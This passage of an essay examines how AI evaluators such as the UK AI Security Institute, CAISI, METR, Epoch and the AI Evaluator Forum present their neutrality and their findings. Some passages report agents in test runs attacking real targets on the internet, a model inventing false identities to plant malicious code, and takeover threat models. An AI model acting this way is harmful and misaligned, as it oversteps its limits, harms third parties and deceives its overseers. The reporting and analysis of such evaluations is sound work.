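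The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the About page from before the move. Someone in both jobs cannot leave every policy question to other people. She could still act as an honest broker, but outsiders would not usually see her advice, so they could not judge whether she had done so.

The institute's mission has become more modest over the same period. It once promised to minimise surprise to humanity, and now aims to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways of reducing them.

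### What civil servants may say about policy

The institute's staff work under the Civil Service Code, which has had a basis in law since 2010. The code requires civil servants to present facts and options accurately and not to ignore inconvenient evidence. It also requires them to serve governments of any party equally well and to carry out ministers' decisions. A tester who finds something alarming must therefore tell ministers, even if the news is unwelcome, but may not campaign against their response.

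Under more detailed rules on political activity, senior officials and many in the grades just below them may not speak or write publicly on matters of national political controversy. Junior staff have more freedom, though many need permission. No civil servant may release official information without authority, and officials who appear before a parliamentary committee speak for ministers.

A researcher at the institute can publish a paper, explain its methods at a conference, discuss the uncertainty in its results and describe the government's policy, but can't write a newspaper article urging Parliament to license AI models after ministers have rejected the idea. Forecasts are less clear. A statement that AI will soon exceed human abilities is a technical prediction, but it becomes politically awkward once politicians are arguing over whether to pause AI development.

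METR voluntarily promised not to advocate faster or slower progress, and later removed that promise from its website. The institute's staff cannot drop the Civil Service Code, so their restraint is more dependable, but it reveals less about what they think. Their restraint also isn't neutrality between policies, because civil servants have to help carry out the current government's position, whereas a nonprofit that stays out of politics can decline to support any government's position. The institute could publish accurate results and still be unable to say that ministers had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

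The restriction on opinions mostly ends when someone leaves. The institute's About page listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in 2026. By the end of June he was co-founder and chief scientist of a new research organisation, Resolution, and had given an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. According to Reed's summary of the interview, Irving expects that full superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, could arrive within two to three years, and he sees no compelling evidence that companies' alignment plans will still work through the transition to it. The interview also covered whether governments should slow AI development. Irving probably held some of these views before he left, but a reader of the institute's official pages would not have learned of them.

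### How the institute words an alarming finding

On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. Such simulations, called cyber ranges, let testers watch a model attack computers without putting a real organisation at risk. After an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed an easier range in April, the institute built a series of new ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The range that the OpenAI models broke into, Zero Energy, had stronger defences, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

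The title of the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) uses a neutral verb, "solve", for a cyberattack. The institute reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. It calls this "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Near the top of the page, it explains that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the models perform in public use.

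Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But it also reports figures that make the result more worrying. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Journalists had the same facts and could choose stronger words. Constantin (2026) put the speed of the attack in the headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

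Advice to the public came from another part of the government, the National Cyber Security Centre, which urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). This division of labour makes it easier for the institute to sound like a neutral scientific body, because it can report a measurement and leave another agency to tell companies what to do about it. METR and Apollo have no such partner, so if they want a finding to lead to action, they must make the recommendation themselves or hope that someone else does.

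The institute will not certify that a model is safe, but it will state publicly that one can do something dangerous. It wrote that the two OpenAI models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help". A single successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack under the test conditions, whereas a long series of failures may only mean that the testers did not draw out everything the model could do. The institute's published conclusions can therefore raise concern about a model more easily than they can relieve it.

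In August 2026 the institute published an account and a technical report about a failure of its own. A week earlier, on 28 July, its security team had noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The institute had given AI agents a security challenge 122 times, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

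The title of the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* refers to "unsanctioned agent behaviour", which draws attention to the agents and away from the institute's own precautions. "Unsanctioned" is also a mild word for attacks on real people. But the opening paragraphs give the facts a critic would need, including the number of runs, the internet access, the disabled filters and the real targets. The cautious wording did not hide an embarrassing result, and the prompt disclosure is better evidence that the institute is neutral about results than anything in its mission statement.

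### The American institute and Paul Christiano

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST writes guidelines and calibrates instruments, and has little power to compel anyone. The institute's May 2024 strategy rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other organisations working on the subject. It was at least as committed to the word "safety" as the British institute, and just as keen to present its work as science.

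The American institute's choice of a head of AI safety led to the first public dispute about its neutrality. Paul Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he pioneered training language models on human feedback, and had founded the centre from which METR later separated. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to his expected appointment and had threatened to resign. According to its unnamed sources, they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo appointed him in April. The objectors were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many there were or whether any resigned.

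Their concern was reasonable for staff at a standards agency. NIST is useful because companies that disagree about much else accept its measurements, and they would stop accepting them if they came to think its testers were committed to a cause. Christiano's views were also well known. In a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) discussed how AI systems might seize control from people and warned his audience that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end".

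His official job was the narrower one of designing and running tests of frontier models, chiefly for abilities that could threaten national security, and advising on how to reduce the risks. He had no authority to block a release or slow down development. The results the institute published while he worked there were undramatic. In late 2024 it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. The two institutes found that o1 performed much like the models they compared it with, except that it did better on some cryptography challenges. These results don't fit well with the fear that an official worried about AI would produce alarming findings. They don't rule out that his views influenced which dangers the institute chose to study, although those dangers were also of obvious interest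 to national security officials with no connection to effective altruism.

Christiano spoke much more freely in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover. Field (2026) described the message as chilling in *'Sock puppets'*.

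Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In a podcast interview, he gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slows development down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The two estimates are compatible, since a system could have that power without using it. He argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

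By then Christiano had joined OpenAI's board, so Patel introduced him as speaking "as a private citizen". This phrase separates a person's opinions from their office, much as civil service rules do, but with less force. The lectures add no evidence about whether Christiano's beliefs distorted NIST's work, which is what his critics feared in 2024. Those critics might feel that the lectures proved them right about his beliefs, but they already knew about them when they objected. The lectures also show how much an official test report can differ from the views of the person responsible for it, which is a good reason to let other people repeat the tests.

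### A center for standards and innovation

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the change and described the new body as pro-innovation and pro-science. He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

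The mission changed with the name, from advancing the science of AI safety to serving as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Lutnick told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to compare American AI with that of rival countries, and to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' models. He also told it to represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation by other governments.

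CAISI's task of arguing against foreign regulation is advocacy, so the center is not neutral about policy, even if every benchmark score it publishes is correct. The British institute's published mission includes no comparable instruction. CAISI advocates openly, so it does not fit Pielke's description of stealth advocacy. But a foreign government considering new AI rules would have reason to treat CAISI's advice as coming from the other side of a negotiation.

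The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. PYMNTS still used the word "safety" for Fall's job in its headline, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), though the center had dropped the word from its name a year before.

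*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier AI in August 2026 but decided not to release it publicly. Some secrecy is sensible when a test could teach people how to build weapons, but outsiders who don't know the government's criteria cannot judge whether it is applying them fairly.

On 29 September 2026, the White House ordered another change of vocabulary, an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers websites, reports and official letters, and that President Trump called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". NIST updated its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, the next day, and the page is now titled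 *Super intelligence*. Agencies have not followed the order consistently, and some still use both terms on the same page.

The order changes the term to "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. In federal documents, the term now covers any AI system, including a spam filter, and is meant as praise. Researchers who worry about loss of control use "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, often as a warning. The term's use in the name of a federal testing body therefore doesn't show that the body shares those researchers' expectations.

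### The international network

The institutes' shared organisation changed its name too. Officials from nine countries and the European Union launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, at a meeting the US government convened in San Francisco. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

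The new name was practical because it avoided the word "safety". By then neither the British nor the American member called itself a safety institute, and the word would have been awkward for an administration that had just rejected it. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test and report the margin of error. "Measurement" also fairly described what the members did together, since they had already run several joint testing exercises under the old name. But the new name makes it less obvious that someone has to decide what to measure.

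### A new mandate or a new label?

The renamings could mean that the governments changed what they wanted from their testers, or that the testers kept doing the same work under names politicians found easier to accept. Judging by the testers' published tests, the explanation differs between the two countries.

British testing has changed little in its main subjects. In May 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it published results for five models that it did not name. It had examined their knowledge of chemistry and biology, their skill at cyberattacks, their ability to act as agents and how easily users could get round their safeguards. The 2026 reports are franker, with model names in their titles, and deal with far more capable systems, but cyberattacks, agents and safeguards are still central. (The institute began naming models in late 2024, so the new name did not cause that change.)

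It still studies how models behave as well as what they can do. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which an OpenAI model invented false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. No real systems were involved. These tests fit the word "security" because they concern hacking, but they are just as relevant to whether people can trust an AI agent to stay within limits. For Britain, the evidence mostly supports Kyle's statement that the work would not change. The exceptions are bias and discrimination, which the government dropped, and criminal misuse, which it expanded.

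The American evidence points more towards a new mandate. The institute's best-known reports from 2024 examined American models before their release. In autumn 2025 the renamed center published a comparison of American models with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that DeepSeek's models performed worse, were easier for attackers to hijack and more often repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Lutnick cited the comparison to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well be right, but the center's questions followed from its new instructions, and the findings suited the department that had issued those instructions. The test for political narratives is especially revealing because it treats bias as a proper subject for government testers when the bias is foreign.

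CAISI also kept its testing relationships with American companies, though on renegotiated terms, and it still works with the British institute. In July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint study of another Chinese model. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. The study compares Kimi K3 with other models and shows 95% confidence intervals. Either institute could have done this work under its old name, because the procedure doesn't depend on whether the testers call it safety, security or standards. Studying a Chinese model fits CAISI's new priorities, but the British institute had its own reasons to want the result, since the cyber risk is the same wherever the model comes from.

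## Where do other evaluation groups place themselves?

Politicians named the British and American institutes, but private evaluators choose how to describe themselves, and people from similar backgrounds have made very different choices. Before he started Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI and tests models. Apollo looks for recruits motivated to work on AI safety, while Epoch takes no position on whether progress in AI is good or bad. Another Epoch co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that creates data to help AI automate people's work.

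In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, discusses both departures and says the new organisations are based on very different beliefs about what to do about AI. He calls Apollo "an AI safety organization" but does not say whether that label also fits Epoch.

### Epoch AI's neutrality

Epoch's stated mission is "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI". It tracks models, hardware and supercomputers, publishes short analyses of trends, and runs a public dashboard of test results. It also designs benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models.

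Sevilla explains Epoch partly by listing what it is not. It is not an AI developer, although its research may help others build better systems. It is not a start-up incubator, although its staff have repeatedly founded start-ups. It is also not a policy think tank, because it informs governments but makes no official policy recommendations. Sevilla gives the example of a government planning to regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would affect and add that the government would have to raise the threshold over time to keep that number small, but it would not officially recommend or oppose the rule.

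This is close to Pielke's science arbiter, but the restraint applies only to the organisation. Epoch encourages its staff to give their personal opinions, which senior British civil servants are not allowed to do on politically controversial subjects.

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page uses the same phrase as Sevilla's essay, describing the organisation as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. METR made a similar promise in 2024, but paired it with a warning of global catastrophe. Epoch instead says its staff disagree about whether AI progress is desirable. It will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down as long as their main purpose is public understanding.

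This is surprising given Epoch's origins. In *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch AI's founders set out to clarify when and how "transformative AI capabilities" would arrive. Effective altruists already commonly used the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch worked closely with Open Philanthropy, and one of Open Philanthropy's researchers advised it. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism.

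Epoch also announced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, as Apollo did a year later. In the comments on that version of *Announcing Epoch*, one participant argued that effective altruists and others invested in AI safety would benefit from seeing the best guesses of people who spent more time on the subject, but that Epoch should still be "mindful of how their work could result in harm". Epoch and Apollo therefore shared a founder and an audience at the start, but only Apollo went on calling itself a safety organisation.

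Epoch's neutrality depends on the belief that people will, on average, make better decisions about AI if everyone knows more about it. When Sevilla's essay *What is Epoch?* appeared on LessWrong, readers there doubted this. One commenter said that three Epoch staff members had recently made "an incredibly bad decision" despite being far better informed than the average reader, probably referring to Mechanize. Someone also pointed out that people once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment.

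The objection has some force, because good data also help people who want to build risky systems sooner. But Epoch's argument is about the average effect of better information, and one start-up is little evidence of that. Calling Mechanize a bad decision also assumes that faster automation is bad. Epoch takes no position on that question, so it has no official reason to regret that its former staff are pursuing faster automation.

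### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch's best-known work, a private benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, caused a dispute over its funding. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and, as of June 2025, was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they explicitly asked, which Sevilla now calls a mistake.

The omission mattered to contributors because some would not want to help an AI company improve its models, and they could not make that choice without knowing who was paying. OpenAI's access also made the scores harder to trust. A company that can see a test's problems could train its models on them, or on similar ones, and the models could then score well without having become better at mathematics in general. Sevilla acknowledges that exclusive access "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's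 models. A benchmark can lose credibility even if the company never misuses its access, because outsiders cannot easily check.

Sevilla promised that Epoch would tell all contributors about funding and name the funders whenever it released a benchmark. It would also keep ownership of new benchmarks and treat AI companies equally, for instance by publishing the problems or offering any company access for a fee. The promises came too late to apply to FrontierMath, and OpenAI was also going to be the only company with access to a harder set of problems that Epoch was then preparing.

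Epoch AI's neutrality on policy did not protect it here, because people could question its relationship with OpenAI without suspecting it of promoting a cause. Unlike METR, Epoch accepts paid work from AI companies, and it names Google among its partners. It charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profits on its public research. Sevilla argues that such work also teaches Epoch what decision-makers need to know. That may be true, but people value Epoch mainly for trustworthy data, so concealing a funder does it particular harm.

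Epoch was more cautious about confidentiality. In 2025 it was considering whether to test models before their release, but worried that non-disclosure agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. METR accepted such limits in its later work with Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

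The two organisations' missions help to explain the difference. For an evaluator that exists to give early warnings, a conclusion may be worth publishing even when most of the evidence has to stay secret. The same report would achieve much less for an organisation that exists to let everyone see the data.

### Transluce, AVERI and the language of oversight

Unlike Apollo, which writes about safety or security, Transluce writes about oversight. It says on its *Governance* page that it is working to build "a robust ecosystem for independent oversight of AI". Oversight is more ambitious than Epoch's "understanding" because it implies that somebody should be able to hold companies to account. But people could support Transluce's aim for different reasons, such as worry about biased hiring systems or about an AI takeover.

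Transluce's work is similarly broad. It investigates incidents, evaluates models, trains AI models to help with oversight, and makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. One of its evaluations dealt with chatbots and mental health, a present-day harm that has little to do with loss of control. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, used to be acting director of CAISI. In February 2026 Transluce published an essay on building technology for AI governance, addressed to technically skilled people "who care about AI going well". Almost anyone could accept that description, including people who would object to joining the AI safety camp.

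The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) more openly promotes a particular policy, independent auditing of frontier AI companies. The nonprofit is led by Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI. It uses "auditing" to mean that outsiders rigorously verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The auditors would need deep but secure access to information the company does not publish.

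METR avoids calling its work auditing. AVERI treats auditing as a goal the field has not yet reached, because even the best outside assessments lack features that are normal in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if someone at the company tried to deceive the auditors.

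In Pielke's terms, AVERI is an issue advocate, because it wants one particular arrangement to prevail. But that arrangement concerns how to produce evidence, not how fast AI should develop. AVERI's case for it appeals both to people who want more AI and to people who want less. It argues that if nobody can tell whether a system is trustworthy, some organisations will avoid useful systems and others will adopt dangerous ones.

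AVERI also does technical work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI tested Google's Gemini model on questions that Google could not see. Evaluators usually test a model through the company's own interface, which lets the company read their questions. They could avoid this if they had the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but companies almost never share them.

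A team of thirty authors led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined described a way to protect both sides' secrets that relies partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what software it is running. The pilot left some things unverified and required some trust in Google. But it addressed the weakness that damaged confidence in FrontierMath, since a company cannot train a model on questions it has never seen.

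The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights, came to evaluation as a professional advocate and does not present itself as a laboratory. It describes its field as issues where technology shapes "our fundamental rights and freedoms". CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company could respond to a complaint about discrimination by pointing to a favourable assessment of catastrophic risks.

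### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

CDT, METR and Transluce all belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs. When Transluce announced the forum's public launch in San Diego, it described the forum as a "collaborative network" of independent evaluation organisations "working in the public interest". The speakers at the launch came from METR, Transluce, AVERI, the research organisation RAND, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

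Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist and a critic of the Forum, writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that it has twelve members. They call themselves "leading research organizations" and say their purpose is to advance the "rigor, credibility, and impact" of independent evaluations. That statement of purpose does not use the word "safety", although several members have close ties to the AI safety camp.

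The AI Evaluator Forum released its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. It includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), points to early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 as evidence of an emerging consensus on the conditions that independent evaluators need. They also cite it on a common access problem, that companies give evaluators very little time.

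On independence, AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake the company's competitors own in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the company or a direct competitor at the same time.

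These rules have gaps, which Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares with practice in medicine and science. The question about simultaneous employment does not cover someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own list of disclosures. METR therefore disclosed more than the question required, but if a less forthcoming evaluator filled in the same checklist, readers might never learn of such talks.

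AEF-1's rule against control covers only the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking it. OpenAI named the company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He compares the control rule with a policy of two American heart associations, which lets panel members with ties to a competing drug maker join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

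Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned their skills at the companies that build them, so a four-year ban on former employees might exclude some of the best testers. Bak-Coleman's case is strongest for asking testers to disclose recent jobs, which would exclude nobody. The problem he raises about future access is harder to fix. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to please the company, and no checklist can remove that reason while companies decide whom to invite.

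### What "evaluator" offers that "AI safety" does not

People with very different worries about AI can call themselves evaluators or support independent evaluation. Many signatories of the Forum's letter would struggle to agree on what "AI safety" means. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury also signed, although the paper she wrote with Kalkar and colleagues criticises the field's concentration on catastrophic risk.

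A professional identity also gives outsiders something they can check. They can find out whether a company owns part of an evaluator, or whether the evaluator published its methods, much more easily than they can verify how much it worries about catastrophe. Knowing how much it worries would also reveal little about the quality of its tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose another professional rule, that a finding should apply only to the version of a system that evaluators examined and the uses they considered, so that a favourable result cannot become a general endorsement of the developer. An evaluator could follow that rule whatever its staff believed about the future of AI.

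Legislators can define "independent evaluator" in law more easily than "safety organisation". Connecticut has created a pilot programme that lets the state choose up to five independent verification organisations. A California law will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months. The federal government removed the word "safety" from the name of its own testing body in 2025, so groups that want a federal licence have a practical reason to call themselves evaluators.

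Shared minimum conditions could also give evaluators more bargaining power. If only one evaluator insists on the right to publish its findings, a company can choose another that does not. The company has fewer alternatives if all the well-known evaluators insist on the same conditions. This only works if evaluators keep to those conditions when a valuable invitation is at stake, and if companies cannot turn to consulting firms that never adopted them.

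Gieryn's account of boundary work suggests a less flattering interpretation, because the Forum's members are writing standards for work they hope to do themselves. Their motives may be good, since the people who do a job often know best what it requires. But Bak-Coleman is right that an organisation cannot grant itself independence, and he questions the members' independence partly because of their funding.

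The professional label also doesn't determine which dangers deserve attention. An evaluator can satisfy rules about ownership and employment and still test only for the risks its founders feared from the start. METR and Apollo chose their own subjects, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which systems need independent evaluation and which risks justify regulation. Evaluators would then apply those criteria.

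The public may not distinguish between the labels "neutral scientist" and "safety advocate." CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators. Its headline defines the new profession as preventing AI from killing everyone, the AI safety camp's greatest fear. Huo's (2026) national radio story, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

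| Organisation | Own description | Legal form | Stance on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Research organisation improving society's understanding of where AI is heading | Nonprofit | Makes no official recommendations; neutral on AI progress |
| Transluce | Research lab building public technology for understanding AI systems | Nonprofit | Promotes independent oversight |
| AVERI | Institute for research on verifying and evaluating AI | Nonprofit | Advocates audits of frontier AI companies |
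| CDT | Organisation working where technology shapes rights and freedoms | Nonprofit | Campaigns openly; wants assessment to protect people, not companies |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest | Membership network chaired by Transluce | Urges companies to accept minimum conditions for evaluation |

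## Can evaluators keep their own views out of their results?

The AI Evaluator Forum's checklist can reveal whether a company controls an evaluator, but it doesn't cover choices such as how to title a graph. METR faced that choice in 2025, after its trial with experienced programmers produced a result that fit poorly with what many of its staff believed. In August 2025 it published a note on how it communicates research, and Apollo Research published its own norms in November. Both organizations promise accuracy, but METR also explains why that promise leaves many choices open.

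### Two sets of rules for reporting

In its note, METR rejects two extremes. At one extreme, an evaluator would communicate only the conclusions it thinks people should draw. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but only if the evaluator's view of the world is right, and METR admits that its own views are often systematically wrong. At the other extreme, an evaluator would publish its exact data and leave all interpretation to readers. This would limit the damage done by its own opinions, but readers who are in a hurry or new to the subject would make predictable mistakes.

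METR writes its own summaries because otherwise people who know less about the research would write them. It tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report, and it expects to keep adjusting how it does this.

METR is firmer about a few principles. It tries not to pursue clicks at the expense of people's understanding. It aims its research at "an intelligent, informed and sceptical audience" and avoids tests that it considers meaningless but likely to provoke strong emotions. It says that "advocacy-shaped" communication can have a place, but that it generally puts accuracy, integrity and rigour first, even when this reduces its influence. METR thus declines the role of Pielke's issue advocate without criticising those who take it. "Generally" allows exceptions, and the note doesn't explain what would justify one.

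Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains five norms on communication. Apollo commits to reporting its findings truthfully, directly and accurately to governments, companies and the public. It invites peer review and wants to prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. It also says it focuses on "justifiable, grounded policy proposals derived from our work".

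Evidence can rule out some proposals but is rarely enough to choose one. If Apollo found that a model deceived its supervisors in 5% of test runs, a government would still need a view about costs, freedom and acceptable risk to choose a response.

Apollo's publishing rules could also affect what outsiders believe. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify making it more open, because some of Apollo's research could be dangerous if misused. As a result, the public sees only a selection of Apollo's work, chosen partly according to Apollo's own assessment of the risks. Apollo says it seeks diverse views to avoid blind spots, but unlike METR, it doesn't discuss what to do when a result conflicts with its staff's beliefs.

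### The programmers who slowed down

METR's example was the trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Defining the tasks in advance mattered because AI can increase other measures of output, such as lines of code, without saving time.

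For tasks in the AI group, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time. The researchers divided the expected time with AI by the expected time without it and subtracted one, so a negative result would mean AI saved time.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, a little below the 24% they had predicted. Economics experts had forecast savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

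Even the 19% figure depended on a choice of method. In the raw averages, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer. But the developers' forecasts suggested that this group had, by chance, been given slightly harder tasks. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which reduced the difference to 19%, and they reported both figures.

The finding was awkward for METR, which had recently reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours and were improving rapidly. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared for it. They also feared that people would conclude from the trial that AI tools were useless in general.

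METR considered basing the title of its main graph on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup". There was a respectable scientific case for this, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero, while the gap between expectation and reality was large and more likely to occur in other settings. METR nevertheless started from "AI Slows Down Developers", because it had measured a real slowdown, and playing it down would mislead people if METR was overestimating AI. It then added details about the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks to the title and subtitle.

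This is good evidence that METR tries to be neutral about results, since it had a motive and a plausible excuse to choose the softer title but didn't. The account of its reasoning is METR's own, but anyone can check which title it used.

A researcher's beliefs can also influence how hard they look for mistakes. Because the slowdown was surprising, Becker and colleagues investigated 21 factors that might have contributed to it. They found evidence for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their code and the unreliability of the AI tools, and evidence against six. The other ten remained unclear. The investigation was thorough and useful, but researchers who examine unexpected results more closely than expected ones will find more reasons to doubt the unexpected ones.

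METR (2026) said in a February update that its original figure no longer described current tools. It had started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

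METR believes these estimates understate the benefit, because the people who gained most from AI were increasingly unwilling to work without it, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

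METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. This interpretation was closer to what many of its staff already believed, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the original finding of a slowdown. METR supported it with surveys and published the data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February uses bolder wording, stating that the new data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration" before explaining that the method had become unreliable.

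### How sure does an evaluator need to be?

METR's dilemma was about how to present a measurement. Some philosophers argue that values enter science earlier, when researchers decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. The classic statement of this view is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

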